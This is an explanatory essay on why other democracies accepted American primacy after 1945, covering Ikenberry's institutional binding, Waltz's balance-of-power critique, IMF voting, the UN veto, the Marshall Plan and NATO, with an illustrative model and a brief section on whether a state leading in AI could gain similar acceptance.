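# Institutional binding and the acceptance of American primacy after 1945, and whether an AI leader could be accepted the same way

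## What is there to explain about American primacy after 1945?

The United States came out of the Second World War far richer than any other country. Over the following decades, most of the other industrial democracies joined alliances and organisations that it led, and they stayed in them after the Soviet Union, the enemy those alliances had faced, dissolved in 1991. Political scientists disagree about why. In this debate, primacy means that one state is clearly stronger than any other, whether or not the others accept it. Hegemony usually means that such a state uses its primacy to organise relations among states, with some consent from them. Not every definition of hegemony requires consent. The foreign-policy scholar Kori Schake, in *American Dominance of the International Order*, defines a hegemon simply as the state that sets and enforces the rules.

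### The American position in 1945

In *The economics of World War II*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (1998) estimates the great powers' wartime output in international dollars, which correct for price differences between countries.

| | Output 1938 (billion) | Output 1945 (billion) | Armed forces 1945 (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800 | 1,474 | 11.4 |
| Soviet Union | 359 | 343 | 12.1 |
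| United Kingdom | 284 | 331 | 5.1 |
| Germany with Austria | 375 | 322 | 7.8 |
| Japan | 169 | 144 | 7.7 |
| France | 186 | 101 | – |
| Italy | 141 | 92 | – |

*Harrison's estimates, at 1990 prices. The German and Japanese forces are those in the field before the surrenders.*

American output had almost doubled in seven years, while French output had fallen by nearly half. In 1945 the United States produced a little over half of these powers' combined output, more than four times as much as the Soviet Union and about one and a half times as much as Britain, Germany, Austria, Japan, France and Italy put together. Harrison warns that his output figures are only indicative, but no plausible error would close gaps of that size.

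The table leaves out China, India and most of the rest of the world, so the American share of world output was smaller than the table shows. Common estimates put it at about 27 per cent in 1950, when Europe and Japan had begun to recover. The American lead was wider in manufacturing and finance. According to the National WWII Museum's *Great Responsibilities and New Global Power* (2020), the United States in 1945 made more than half of the world's manufactured goods, sold over a third of its exports and held roughly two-thirds of its gold reserves.

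Military power was less lopsided. The Soviet Union had slightly more people in its armed forces, and its troops occupied the eastern half of Europe. The Americans had no equal at sea or in the air. By Harrison's count, they built about three-quarters of the major warships that the six main belligerents produced between 1942 and 1944, and more combat aircraft than Germany, Italy and Japan combined. They were also the only ones with atomic weapons until 1949.

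The United States led the founding of an unusual number of international bodies. In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund, to oversee exchange rates and lend to countries in difficulty, and the World Bank, to lend for reconstruction and development. In 1945 fifty-one states founded the United Nations, with a Security Council on which the United States holds one of five permanent seats. Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947 to lower trade barriers. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the basis of NATO, committed the United States, Canada and ten European countries to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. In 1951 the United States signed a security treaty with Japan and defence pacts with the Philippines and with Australia and New Zealand. It also put over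 $13 billion into rebuilding western Europe through the Marshall Plan.

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) is the fullest statement of the view that international institutions made American power acceptable. Ikenberry argues that no great power had ever tried to institutionalise a postwar order as thoroughly as the United States did after 1945. Britain had made much less use of institutions when it led in the nineteenth century. To Ikenberry, the American choice seems odd at first because the United States accepted some limits on what it could do at the height of its strength, even though the new institutions left it a good deal of freedom.

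### Why one might expect a coalition against the strongest

The behaviour of the weaker states is even odder, at least from the standpoint of balance-of-power theory. The theory rests on the observation that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their agreements, so each must look after its own safety. A state much stronger than the rest could attack or coerce any of them, and a country that waits to see whether it will may find out too late. According to the theory, weaker states therefore balance against the stronger one by arming or forming alliances.

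Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern proponent, restated it in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). His examples are rulers who provoked resistance when they tried to dominate Europe, from the Habsburg emperor Charles V through Louis XIV and Napoleon to Wilhelm II and Hitler. Waltz also notes that the last four grand coalitions, two against Napoleon and one in each world war, broke up once they had won, because victory removed the common enemy and left some of the partners much stronger than before.

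All five of those rulers were aggressors, but Waltz argues that even if a dominant state acts with moderation and restraint, weaker states will worry about how it will act later. Governments change, and so do their interests. A strong state can easily promise to go on behaving well, but nobody can punish it for breaking that promise. It lacks a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others believe because the promiser would lose by breaking it or cannot break it. Waltz doubts that a dominant state can make such a commitment through international institutions, because he thinks they last in their original form only as long as they serve the major interests of the powerful states that created them.

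By this reasoning, the countries of western Europe, and Japan once it regained its independence, had reason to keep their distance from the United States after 1945, but they tied themselves to it instead. Ikenberry adds that if the weaker states expected American power to decline as others recovered, they might have done better to wait and bargain for more favorable terms later.

For the first four decades, the obvious explanation is that America's allies were balancing against the Soviet Union instead. It was poorer than the United States but much closer, and it had an army in the middle of Germany. Western Europeans who wanted protection from it could get it only from the United States. Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War reinforced cooperation among the democracies, which makes it hard to judge how much the institutions contributed in those years.

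This is why the period after 1991 matters so much in the debate. The Soviet Union was gone, and by Ikenberry's reckoning the United States led its nearest rival in both wealth and arms by a wider margin than any leading state in three centuries. If the Soviet threat had held the alliances together, they should have loosened. Many observers predicted that they would. According to Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011), the prevailing argument throughout the 1990s was that a world with a single great power could not last. Waltz wrote in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) that other powers, alone or in concert, would bring American power into balance. Others predicted rival trading blocs, or that Germany and Japan would again pursue their own strategies.

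By 2000 very little of this had happened. Ikenberry found hardly any evidence that other states were trying to organise a coalition against the United States, and NATO was taking in new members. Waltz did not regard the theory as refuted. He argued that it can be used to predict that a balance will return, but not when. He attributed the delay to the Cold War not having left enough great powers to form a new balance quickly, as earlier great wars had. His candidates for restoring the balance were the European Union or a German-led coalition, China, Japan and, further off, Russia.

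A prediction without a date is hard to test, and the same defence could be made in any year when no balance had formed. Waltz's list of candidates is more useful. In the quarter-century since, China has become the main rival of the United States, while Germany and Japan, which were also wealthy enough to arm on a large scale, have remained its allies. So the theory failed among the industrial democracies but not everywhere, and that narrower failure needs explaining.

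### What a victor can do with its power

Ikenberry starts from the end of a great war, when the old order has been destroyed and the winner holds what he calls a windfall of power. He says the winner has three broad choices. It can dominate, using its strength to get its way in repeated disputes over who gains what. It can abandon the other states, withdrawing and staying out of their disputes. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that other states will support willingly.

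The third course could benefit the victor most over time, because a state with willing partners does not have to keep coercing them. It is also the hardest to carry out, because the weaker and defeated states know that the victor could still take either of the other two. They have to decide whether to cooperate before they can know which course it will finally take.

Weaker states therefore have two fears. One is that the strong state will dominate them, using its power to dictate to them now or once they depend on it. Waltz saw little evidence in Central America, where the United States intervened repeatedly over a century, that it restrained itself when no rival stood in its way. Close allies have voiced the same unease. During the dispute over the invasion of Iraq, the French president, Jacques Chirac, argued that a community with only one dominant power is "always a dangerous one and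 provokes reactions".

Weaker states also fear abandonment, meaning that the strong state will leave when they need it. Europeans had seen this happen after the First World War, when they tried to draw the United States into a commitment to their security and it never joined the League of Nations that its own president had proposed. The fear persisted after NATO was founded. Waltz notes that from the 1950s on, western European governments doubted that an American president would use nuclear weapons on their behalf and so put American cities at risk. Japan had similar worries in the 1970s, after President Carter moved to withdraw some of the American troops in South Korea.

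Easing one of these fears tends to worsen the other. An American garrison in Germany makes abandonment less likely, but it also gives Washington leverage over the German government. A leader that pulls back to show it doesn't want to rule looks like it is preparing to leave. Ikenberry argues that binding institutions can ease both fears at once by keeping the strong state committed and limiting what it can do.

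### Who accepted American primacy, and who did not

Ikenberry (2011), in *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of his later book *Liberal Leviathan*, writes that the American-led order existed inside one half of a divided system during the Cold War. Popular accounts often describe it as if the whole world had agreed to it. Schake writes that the United States did not provoke the opposition strong states usually meet, because it legitimated its power by taking part in institutions and letting the same rules constrain it. That describes western Europe better than it describes the world. Ikenberry compares the western Europeans, and later the East Asian allies, to the individuals in Thomas Hobbes's political theory who hand power to a sovereign for safety. He also reports a widespread view that only the Europeans and Japanese ever "elected" the United States to its position, and that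 the states now rising did not.

The Soviet Union sent delegates to Bretton Woods but never ratified the agreements, and it organised eastern Europe into its own bloc and military alliance. It did join the United Nations, where it had a veto. After the communist victory of 1949, China allied with Moscow and within a year was fighting American troops in Korea. India, Egypt, Indonesia, Yugoslavia and many newly independent countries declined to join either camp and later called themselves non-aligned. Many of them belonged to the United Nations and the Monetary Fund, so joining an organisation that the United States had helped to found is poor evidence that a government accepted American leadership.

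Not all the states that went along with American primacy consented to it. Some acquiesced, which means they went along because resistance would have failed or done them too much harm. Acquiescence can look just like consent from outside, since nobody resists in either case. Some scholars explain the lack of resistance in the 1990s as acquiescence, arguing that American power was by then too great for any coalition to match. West Germany and Japan entered the order under military occupation, when they could hardly refuse, so there is better evidence of consent in their staying after they had regained their sovereignty and grown rich.

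Consent can also have a motive unrelated to rules or institutions. American leadership reassured Europeans partly because the United States was across the Atlantic. Waltz quotes a senior European diplomat as saying, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." The diplomat meant that any European leader would itself be a hegemon, and Waltz adds that a distant hegemon is better than one next door.

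### Why the case comes up for artificial intelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models existing at a given time, and an AI leader is a state whose companies or government hold the most capable AI by a clear margin. That lead might be modest and brief. The most extreme lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough for its holder to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and to keep that position. The United States did not have one in 1945. It could not force the Soviet army out of eastern Europe, and its atomic monopoly lasted four years. People who think about AI leadership turn to the postwar case partly because a group of weaker states came to live with a much stronger one without combining against it. Other countries would also face the same two fears about an AI leader, that it will use its AI to dictate to them or that it will keep the benefits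 and the protection for itself. The comparison is less secure for a decisive strategic advantage, since other states may then stop resisting only because resistance has become useless.

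## How can a dominant state make itself acceptable by binding itself?

Ikenberry's answer is institutional binding: tying states, including the strongest, to shared organisations and rules that make their power harder to use arbitrarily. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) used the idea to explain why the American alliances had outlived the Soviet threat. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry turned it into a general account of what leading states do after major wars, centred on a bargain between the strong state and the weaker ones. It is fairly easy to see why both sides might want such a bargain, but harder to see why the weaker states would believe that the strong one will keep to it.

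### What each side gets

The leading state accepts limits on how it uses its power, and in return weaker states agree to take part in an order that suits the leader. Ikenberry calls the leader's side of this bargain "strategic restraint", which means giving up some gains now for willing cooperation later. *Democracy, Institutions, and American Restraint* (Ikenberry 2002) offers two reasons why a state at the height of its strength might agree to such limits.

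One reason for a dominant state to bind itself is that its strength may not last. If it expects others to catch up, it can use its present advantage to set up rules it likes and hope they still hold when it is weaker. Ikenberry describes this as an investment. The other reason is that threatening and rewarding other states case by case takes a lot of resources, and a leader whose partners accept the rules has to do much less of it. Neither reason requires generosity. George Kennan, then head of policy planning at the State Department, wrote in 1948 that the United States needed a pattern of relationships that would let it "maintain this position of disparity" in wealth without endangering its security.

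The investment makes sense only to a leader that expects to decline and believes that institutions can outlast the power that created them. A state that expects to stay on top indefinitely has no need to prepare for a weaker future. A leader that shared Waltz's doubts about institutions might still build some to reduce the work of enforcement, but it would not count on them after it declined.

Ikenberry thinks holding out for better terms later is less attractive to the weaker states than it sounds. Without an agreement, every dispute goes to the stronger side, so they would lose more in the meantime. A country rebuilding after a war can't easily bear those losses and wants gains now, while the leader is rich enough to wait for its gains. This difference makes a trade possible. An agreement also saves the weaker states what they would otherwise spend preparing for domination or abandonment.

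In *Power and liberal order*, Ikenberry (2005) distinguishes two bargains the United States made with its European and Asian partners. In what he calls the realist bargain, it gave them military protection and access to its markets and technology in return for diplomatic, economic and logistical support. In the liberal bargain, they accepted its leadership, and it agreed to follow common rules and consult them. Only the liberal bargain depends on binding. A government could have joined for the protection and market access alone, and realists such as Robert Gilpin mainly emphasize those benefits.

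### Lowering the returns to power

Returns to power are what a state can gain by using a momentary advantage. Ikenberry takes the idea from domestic constitutions. A party that wins an election cannot use the army to punish its rivals or the tax office to ruin them, so the losers can accept defeat, knowing that they will survive to fight the next election. If winning meant permanent control, they would be rash to give in. The historian Alex Roland, reviewing *After Victory*, quotes the book's summary that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

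Ikenberry admits that limits on power are never as firm between states as they are inside a country, where courts and police can enforce them. He treats the difference as one of degree. In his scheme, an international order has some constitutional features if its rules stop the leader from turning a temporary gain into a permanent one, and none if it rests on coercion or a balance of power.

His best example comes from trade. In the 1990s the American economy grew while Japan's slumped, so the United States should have been able to win more concessions from Japan. From 1993 the Clinton administration tried to hold Japan to numerical targets for imports, and it threatened sanctions to win more sales for American car makers. The Japanese government largely held out, helped by protests from the European Union. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995, strengthened Japan's position,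 because members had to submit disputes to it and Japan could ask it to declare American sanctions illegal. Japan was the world's second-largest economy and might have held out in any case. Still, the rule on disputes reduced what the United States could gain by threatening sanctions.

### Voice, and why democracy is supposed to help

Rules leave much undecided, so weaker states also want a say in the leader's day-to-day decisions. Voice opportunities are regular channels for influencing those decisions. The term comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished between leaving an organisation (exit) and trying to change it from inside (voice).

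Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, describe American leadership as a "penetrated hegemony", meaning that outsiders can gain access to the leader's own politics. Power in the United States is spread across many offices at several levels of government, so a foreign government or company that fails to persuade one office can try another. Japanese companies lobbied Washington on trade policy with some success, while American companies had no comparable access in Tokyo. Deudney and Ikenberry think this imbalance partly made up for Japan's junior position in the alliance. They argue that the division of power within the American government made American power easier for others to accept, although critics of American foreign policy had often complained that it kept the country from acting as a great power should.

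An open government is also easier for allies to predict. Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, argues that the separation of powers makes it hard for one leader to turn abruptly against another country, while the press and the opposition party reveal how serious a policy is.

Predictability is worth less to an ally than influence, though, because an ally that foresees an unwelcome policy can prepare for it but may be unable to stop it. Elections also bring back Waltz's worry that a new government may not keep old promises. Ikenberry replies that democracies make more consistent and credible policy over the long run than autocracies do.

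He also thinks it mattered that the United States did not seem eager to rule. The State Department's first plan for the postwar economy was a system of free trade that would need little American supervision. But this reluctance did not ease the fear of abandonment, which many Europeans in the 1940s felt more strongly than the fear of domination, and they wanted the United States to commit itself formally.

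### Co-binding

States usually form alliances to combine their strength against an outsider. Deudney and Ikenberry argue that liberal states also use them to restrain one another, a practice they call co-binding. Under co-binding, a government that fears a neighbour brings it into an organisation that constrains them both, rather than arming against it or looking for allies elsewhere, as it normally would. Each can then watch the other's plans, and neither can easily act alone. This restraint is mutual, unlike the binding in an empire, which runs in one direction.

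Their main case is NATO. Its first secretary general, Lord Ismay, reportedly said its purpose was to keep the Russians out, the Americans in and the Germans down. The three aims depended on each other. Western Europe needed German soldiers to balance the Soviet army, but Germany's neighbours had good reason to fear a German army. John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany, held that any German force had to be an integral part of a larger international one. France and the others accepted German rearmament in the 1950s on those terms, with American troops there as a guarantee.

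According to Deudney and Ikenberry, NATO was unusual in how much its members built on top of the treaty. They planned their forces together, set up international commands and created a standing political process for joint decisions, all to make the commitment hard to undo. European governments did something similar in the economy when they founded the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the industries a country would need to make war on its neighbours.

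West Germany and Japan bound themselves the most. Deudney and Ikenberry call them "semi-sovereign" because they regained their legal independence only by giving up much of what great powers normally do. Both adopted constitutions that committed them to a defensive military policy, and both renounced nuclear weapons. West Germany could also bind itself to its neighbours through NATO and the European Community, while Japan had no such organisations around it and relied on its treaty with the United States.

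The binding was far from equal. West Germany hosted American troops but had no garrison of its own in the United States. In the 1950s, some people speculated that a Social Democrat might win power in West Germany and ask the Americans to leave. Ikenberry repeats an Eisenhower administration official's quip that the United States would respond by doubling its forces there.

Deudney and Ikenberry set a definite test for their theory, which is rare in accounts of the postwar order. They wrote that if Germany and Japan went back to behaving like ordinary great powers, the western order would probably not endure, and that if it did endure, their theory would be in question.

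### Why institutions become hard to leave

At this point the leader could still change its mind. Ikenberry argues that it becomes less able to do so over time because institutions bring increasing returns, meaning that they grow more valuable to their members the longer they last. Exporters build factories for markets that a trade agreement has opened. Armies buy equipment that works with their allies' equipment, and officials spend whole careers in joint organisations. As these commitments build up, changing the order would disrupt more people's lives, and a rival order would have to be enough of an improvement to justify the switch. Ikenberry calls the result lock-in.

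Here he differs from Robert Keohane, whose *After Hegemony* (1984) is the standard work on why self-interested states set up institutions. In Keohane's account, states would all gain from cooperating, but each worries that the others will cheat. Institutions help by giving them information about who is complying and by making agreements easier to reach and cheating less attractive. Keohane thought institutions mattered most after a hegemon had declined and could no longer hold cooperation together by itself.

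Ikenberry accepts much of this, but in his account weaker states worry less that a partner will cheat on a particular deal than that it is strong enough to do as it likes. Institutions therefore matter at the start of a hegemony, when the gap in power is widest, as well as at the end. He also thinks institutions change who has influence and which choices are open later, so they can outlast the problem states created them to solve. He took this idea from historical institutionalism, a school of political science that studies how early decisions narrow later ones.

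Ikenberry wrote in *After Victory* that relations among the industrial democracies had become so deep that the kind of cheating Keohane worried about either could not happen or would not really matter.

### Two conditions and three settlements

Leading states did not use binding after every great war, despite its apparent usefulness. After the wars that ended in 1648 and 1713, the victors tried to keep the peace by separating and balancing the power of the major states. Leading states turned to binding institutions only in 1815, and they went much further in 1945.

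Ikenberry explains the differences among the later settlements by two variables: the size of the power gap and whether the states are democracies. A leader that is far ahead can more easily give up short-term gains, and its weaker partners have more to fear and so more reason to want it bound. He thinks commitments between democracies are harder to break because their governments are more open and their institutions become more entangled with each other.

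| | 1815 | 1919 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Britain | United States | United States |
| Power gap | Smaller than in 1945 | Smaller than in 1945 | The widest of the three |
| Governments | Mostly not democratic | Democracies among the western victors | Democracies in the western order |
| Outcome | Regular conferences, but no general guarantee | A League of Nations without the United States | Lasting alliances and economic organisations |

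*The comparison follows Ikenberry's account in After Victory.*

Britain emerged from the Napoleonic wars in 1815 as the leading power, and the victors agreed to keep settling their disputes at conferences. A plan for all of them to guarantee each other's security failed, which Ikenberry attributes mainly to the kind of governments involved. Russia's commitments depended on Tsar Alexander I, whose foreign policy was personal and eccentric, and no one could be sure what he or a successor would do.

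The settlement of 1919 fits Ikenberry's argument less well. The main western victors were democracies, European leaders wanted an American commitment, and President Woodrow Wilson had an ambitious plan for binding institutions. Ikenberry believes a bargain was within reach. He blames its failure on Wilson's stubborn convictions, his poor use of American power, and the allies' conflicting interests.

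He may be right about Wilson, but if so, the two variables only make a settlement more or less likely, and one man's stubbornness can outweigh them. We can also learn little from three cases about which variable matters more. Both were at their most favourable in 1945, when the western states also had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. The contrast with 1815 gives some support to the point about democracy, since even a willing leader could not get binding promises from autocrats.

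### An illustrative model

Some simple arithmetic makes it clearer what binding has to achieve. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a weaker state is deciding whether to join an order led by a much stronger one. Joining brings a benefit, B, of 10. With probability q, the leader will later exploit the weaker state, either by dictating to it or by deserting it once it depends on the leader. The weaker state would then lose L, which is 60. If it stays out and resists, it gets 2. On average, joining is worth B − qL, or 10 − 60q. The state joins only if this is at least 2, so q can be no higher than 8/60, or about 13 per cent.

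| Chance that the leader exploits it (q) | Value of joining | Value of resisting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −8 | 2 | Resist |
| 13.3% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 10% | 4 | 2 | Join |

Institutions that cut q from 30 to 10 per cent therefore lead the weaker state to accept the leader instead of refusing, although the leader is as strong as before. The weaker state does not need to be sure of the leader, but because the possible loss is six times the benefit, a one-in-five chance of that loss is enough to make it refuse.

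Institutions can also reduce the size of the loss. If they limited L to 25, the state would join at any q up to 32 per cent. This is the constitutional idea again, that people can put up with a sizeable chance of losing when they know they won't lose everything.

A leader could also get weaker states to join by punishing those that stay out. Suppose the punishment makes resisting worth −10. At a q of 30 per cent, joining is still worth −8, but that is now the better choice, so the weaker state acquiesces and joins an order from which it expects to lose. Ikenberry makes a similar distinction among hegemonic orders. In a coercive order, the weaker states would overturn it if they could. In another kind, they put up with the leader because it provides something useful, such as protection from a neighbour. In the most institutionalised kind, they could still balance against the leader, but its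 restraint has left them with less to gain by doing so.

In the other half of the model, the leader would gain G by exploiting its partner and lose C by breaking or leaving the arrangement. It keeps its word only if C is at least as large as G. For example, it keeps its word if C is 30 and G is 20.

The two conditions are connected, because the weaker state's estimate of q depends on how often it thinks G will exceed C. Suppose that G still averages 20 but is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 40. An exit cost of 30 would then fail in one case out of four. With q at 25 per cent, joining is worth −5, and the weaker state refuses, even though the leader would keep its word against an average temptation. C has to reach about 35 before the weaker state will join. Raising C from 28 to 36 would lower q from 30 to 10 per cent, as in the table. Binding therefore has to hold against unusually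 large temptations, and surviving ordinary ones is only weak evidence that it will.

### What raises the cost of leaving

Signing a treaty does little by itself to raise C. C rises when the dominant state depends on cooperation that its partners can withdraw. The United States relied on its allies for bases and for diplomatic and economic support, and it stood to lose some of these if it mistreated them. Shared institutions also raise C. A country that leaves NATO's joint commands has to replace what they did for it or manage without.

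Clear rules also help. Ikenberry points out that institutions specify what each state is supposed to do. When a leader breaks a rule that many states share, all of them can see it, and the leader may lose the trust of the rest over a quarrel with one partner. At home, the companies and officials who have built their work around an institution will oppose leaving it, which is why increasing returns are part of the calculation. Some rules also reduce G, as the WTO's did when they made it harder for the United States to profit from threatening Japan.

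Several of these costs depend on the leader needing something from its partners. If it stops needing their bases or markets, C falls, however many organisations they share. A country whose lead is in AI might need less from its partners than the United States did, so C could be lower. This dependence on need also complicates Ikenberry's first variable, the power gap. A wide gap makes weaker states keener on a settlement, but it may also let the leader gain more by exploiting them and leave them less able to respond.

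### Ikenberry's second thoughts

Ikenberry came to see some of this himself. In a 2005 article, he argued that the bargain was under strain because the United States no longer had an equally powerful rival, and its power worried other countries more than it had during the Cold War. The allies also no longer agreed on what threatened them, so the United States found it easier to act alone and they had less reason to depend on it. He still expected the United States to return to common rules, because he thought running the world by coercion would be too great a burden and the country would want good institutions in place before China and India caught up.

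That is hard to reconcile with *After Victory*, which argues that a wider power gap made a binding settlement more likely. Perhaps a wide gap helps when states are founding an order, because the weaker ones badly need a settlement, but does harm later, when the leader is used to managing without them.

In *Reflections on After victory*, Ikenberry (2019) revisited the book after the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. He has conceded that he first overstated his explanation of why the order survived after 1989. Increasing returns look like the weakest part of that explanation. People who profit from an institution will defend it, but those who lose by it can also organise, and if their numbers grow, leaving gets easier every year. Many Americans who blamed open trade for lost jobs and stagnant wages came to support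 leaders who attacked the institutions behind it. A president who depends on these voters may benefit on balance from breaking a trade agreement.

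## What did the United States bind itself to, and what did it keep free?

Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan* restates the argument of his *After Victory* in a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the United States had tied itself into so many institutions and alliances that it could not leave. In the weak version, a president could try to leave but would not want to, and would suffer for trying. The founding agreements give little support to the strong version, because American negotiators kept a way out of almost all of them. The agreements also make it hard to accept Schake's statement that the United States lived under the same rules as everyone else, because it had powers in the Monetary Fund and the Security Council that most members lacked.

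### Votes and vetoes in the Monetary Fund

Each member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a quota, which determines how much it pays in, how much it can borrow and how many votes it has. The *Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944), which delegates to the United Nations Monetary and Financial Conference settled at Bretton Woods, gave every member 250 votes plus one for each $100,000 of its quota. The United States had a quota of $2,750 million and therefore 27,750 votes, while Panama had a quota of $0.5 million and 255 votes.

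According to Leech's *Power Relations in the International Monetary Fund* (1998), the United States held 33 per cent of the votes in 1946. Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the other members could in principle outvote it. Leech calculated that American votes could turn a losing side into a winning one in about 40 per cent of the possible divisions. This calculation ignores which countries tend to side together. The Fund also avoids formal votes, but Leech replies that governments bargaining towards a consensus know how a vote would come out.

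Changes in quotas and most amendments to the agreement needed four-fifths of all the votes. The American negotiators had insisted on this special majority so that their country could block such changes by itself. The Fund later raised the requirement to 85 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), the United States now has 16.49 per cent of the votes, still just enough to block such changes alone.

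| | American share of votes | Majority needed | Share needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 33% | 80% | Over 20% |
| 1996 | 18% | 85% | Over 15% |
| 2025 | 16.49% | 85% | Over 15% |

*Vote shares from Leech and the Congressional Research Service.*

Under the original rule, the United States would have lost its veto by 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the decline in the U.S. voting share as a choice. The United States made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment, but took care to protect its veto.

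John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, warned in 1943 that a rule allowing one country to block decisions would also allow a small group of others to block them. Leech thinks he was right. In 1996 the fifteen members of the European Union had 28 per cent of the votes, enough together to block anything that needed a special majority. The special majority rule that lets the United States veto changes it dislikes also makes it harder for the United States to get the changes it wants.

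The United States can also use its veto by doing nothing. In 2023 the Fund's governors approved a large increase in quotas, which needed the consent of members holding 85 per cent of quotas. By late October 2025, 132 members holding 72.78 per cent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*. The increase could not take effect without the United States. Both the Biden and Trump administrations had asked Congress for the necessary law, but Congress had not passed it. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that in May 2026 the Fund's board extended the deadline for consent again, to 15 November.

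The agreement did restrict what the United States could do with the dollar. Each member set a value for its currency in gold or dollars, and could change it only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium" and after consulting the Fund. The Fund could not object to changes of up to 10 per cent in total. A member that made a larger change over the Fund's objection lost the right to borrow, and the other members could eventually expel it. These penalties threatened Britain, which needed to borrow, more than the United States, which held most of the world's gold.

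Another clause looked more dangerous for Washington. If the Fund ran short of a currency, it could declare that currency scarce, and the other members could then restrict their dealings in it. In 1944 the dollar was the only currency likely to run short, but the Fund never used the clause.

Any member could leave the Fund by sending a written notice, which took effect on the day it arrived. The founders required the agreement of every member to change this right. The United States also escaped its main obligation without leaving, when it stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971.

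### The Security Council

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids its members, including the United States, to use force against other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The Council is supposed to enforce this rule, but the United States and the other four permanent members can each veto enforcement. Each can also block amendments to the Charter, so the other members cannot take its veto away.

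Smaller countries attacked the veto at the founding conference in San Francisco. Tom Connally, a Texas senator in the American delegation, told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft. He had some reason to be blunt, because the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations and might have rejected a Charter without a veto.

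The Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, also had a veto and used it about a hundred times before the United States first used its own, in 1970. Until then, the Americans could usually find enough votes to defeat a resolution they disliked. The Charter legally bound the United States to the rule on force, but the veto let it block any punishment the Council might impose for breaking that rule.

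### Who decided how to spend Marshall aid

Europeans had more say over Marshall Plan money than over American votes. In the summer of 1947, sixteen governments met in Paris to work out what they needed. They first estimated about $29 billion, then cut it to about $22 billion after American officials objected. President Truman asked Congress for $17 billion. Western Europe had received about $13 billion by 1952, mostly in grants. Of that, Britain got about $3.2 billion, France $2.7 billion, Italy $1.5 billion, West Germany $1.4 billion and the Netherlands $1.1 billion.

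In April 1948 the recipients founded the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which decided by unanimous agreement. The American officials running the programme asked it to recommend how to divide the aid. Each government then had to defend its plans to the others, which were competing for the same money. The arguments in 1949 were so bitter that the members handed the problem to two officials, who settled it with fixed percentages.

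Washington kept control of the total amount of Marshall Plan aid. Congress voted the money year by year, and American officials could reject the Europeans' recommendations. Governments also needed American approval to spend the local currency they raised by selling goods the aid had paid for. When Dutch forces attacked the Indonesian republic in December 1948, the United States suspended the aid meant for the Dutch East Indies. The United States had less success in using the programme to reshape Europe. American officials wanted the new Organisation for European Economic Co-operation to have strong powers, but Britain prevented it.

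### How much the North Atlantic Treaty promised

The Atlantic alliance was a much bigger step, since it could involve the United States in another war. In February 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson went through a draft of the treaty with Connally, by then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Arthur Vandenberg, its leading Republican. Most of the changes they wanted were minor, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the published diplomatic records. The exception was Article 5, on what the members would do if someone attacked one of them.

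The Department of State's *The Atlantic Pact* (1949) is Acheson's record of his second meeting with Senators Vandenberg and Connally. Vandenberg wanted to remove the words "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary". He complained that another draft left it unclear who would judge what action was necessary. Connally worried that the treaty might seem to commit the country to war automatically. He thought the United States was giving so much that it should insist on safeguards for Congress's power to declare war. Charles Bohlen, one of Acheson's advisers, agreed that in one sense the United States was giving more than it would get, but he said the pact would work only if all the parties joined willingly.

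The final text of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* requires each member to respond to an attack on another by taking "forthwith" such action "as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The phrase "it deems" answered Vandenberg's question, since it lets each government judge for itself. Under Article 11, members carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional processes, so Congress kept its power over war. As CEPA's *Willfully Vague* points out, members have no obligation to send forces.

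The Senate also kept control over military aid. According to Time, Acheson told senators that if they approved the treaty, they could not consistently refuse to help arm western Europe, but they could decide how much to give. Europeans followed these debates closely. Time reported that western European nations had a "sickening sensation" of being left in the lurch when Senator Forrest Donnell of Missouri objected to a "moral commitment to fight".

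The treaty was stricter than the Fund's agreement in one respect, because no member could leave during the treaty's first twenty years. Since 1969, any member has been able to leave one year after giving notice to the American government.

### Soldiers under a joint command

The treaty's loose wording made the presence of American troops more important. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States sent four more divisions to Europe, and the allies created an integrated command, with Dwight Eisenhower as its first supreme commander. With American soldiers in the path of a Soviet attack, a president would have found it hard to decide that no action was necessary.

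The command gave an American general more authority over the allies' armies than it gave the allies over the American army. Every supreme commander has been an American officer. He has also commanded the American forces in Europe, and in that job he answers to the president. Each government decides which units to assign to NATO and can take them back. The Senate approved the four divisions in 1951 but resolved that the president should consult Congress before sending more. The resolution had no legal force, though it showed the allies that the number could change.

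Eisenhower wrote in 1951 that if American troops in Europe were not home within ten years, the whole project would have failed. American plans to withdraw in those years failed, and the usual explanation is that the European allies were too weak to face the Soviet Union alone. Byun (2024), in *Stuck Onshore*, argues that the allies also had an incentive to obstruct a European military build-up and keep the Americans in place. A country that sees its neighbour building up a large army may attack before the army is ready, so a European force meant to replace the Americans could have brought on the war it was supposed to prevent.

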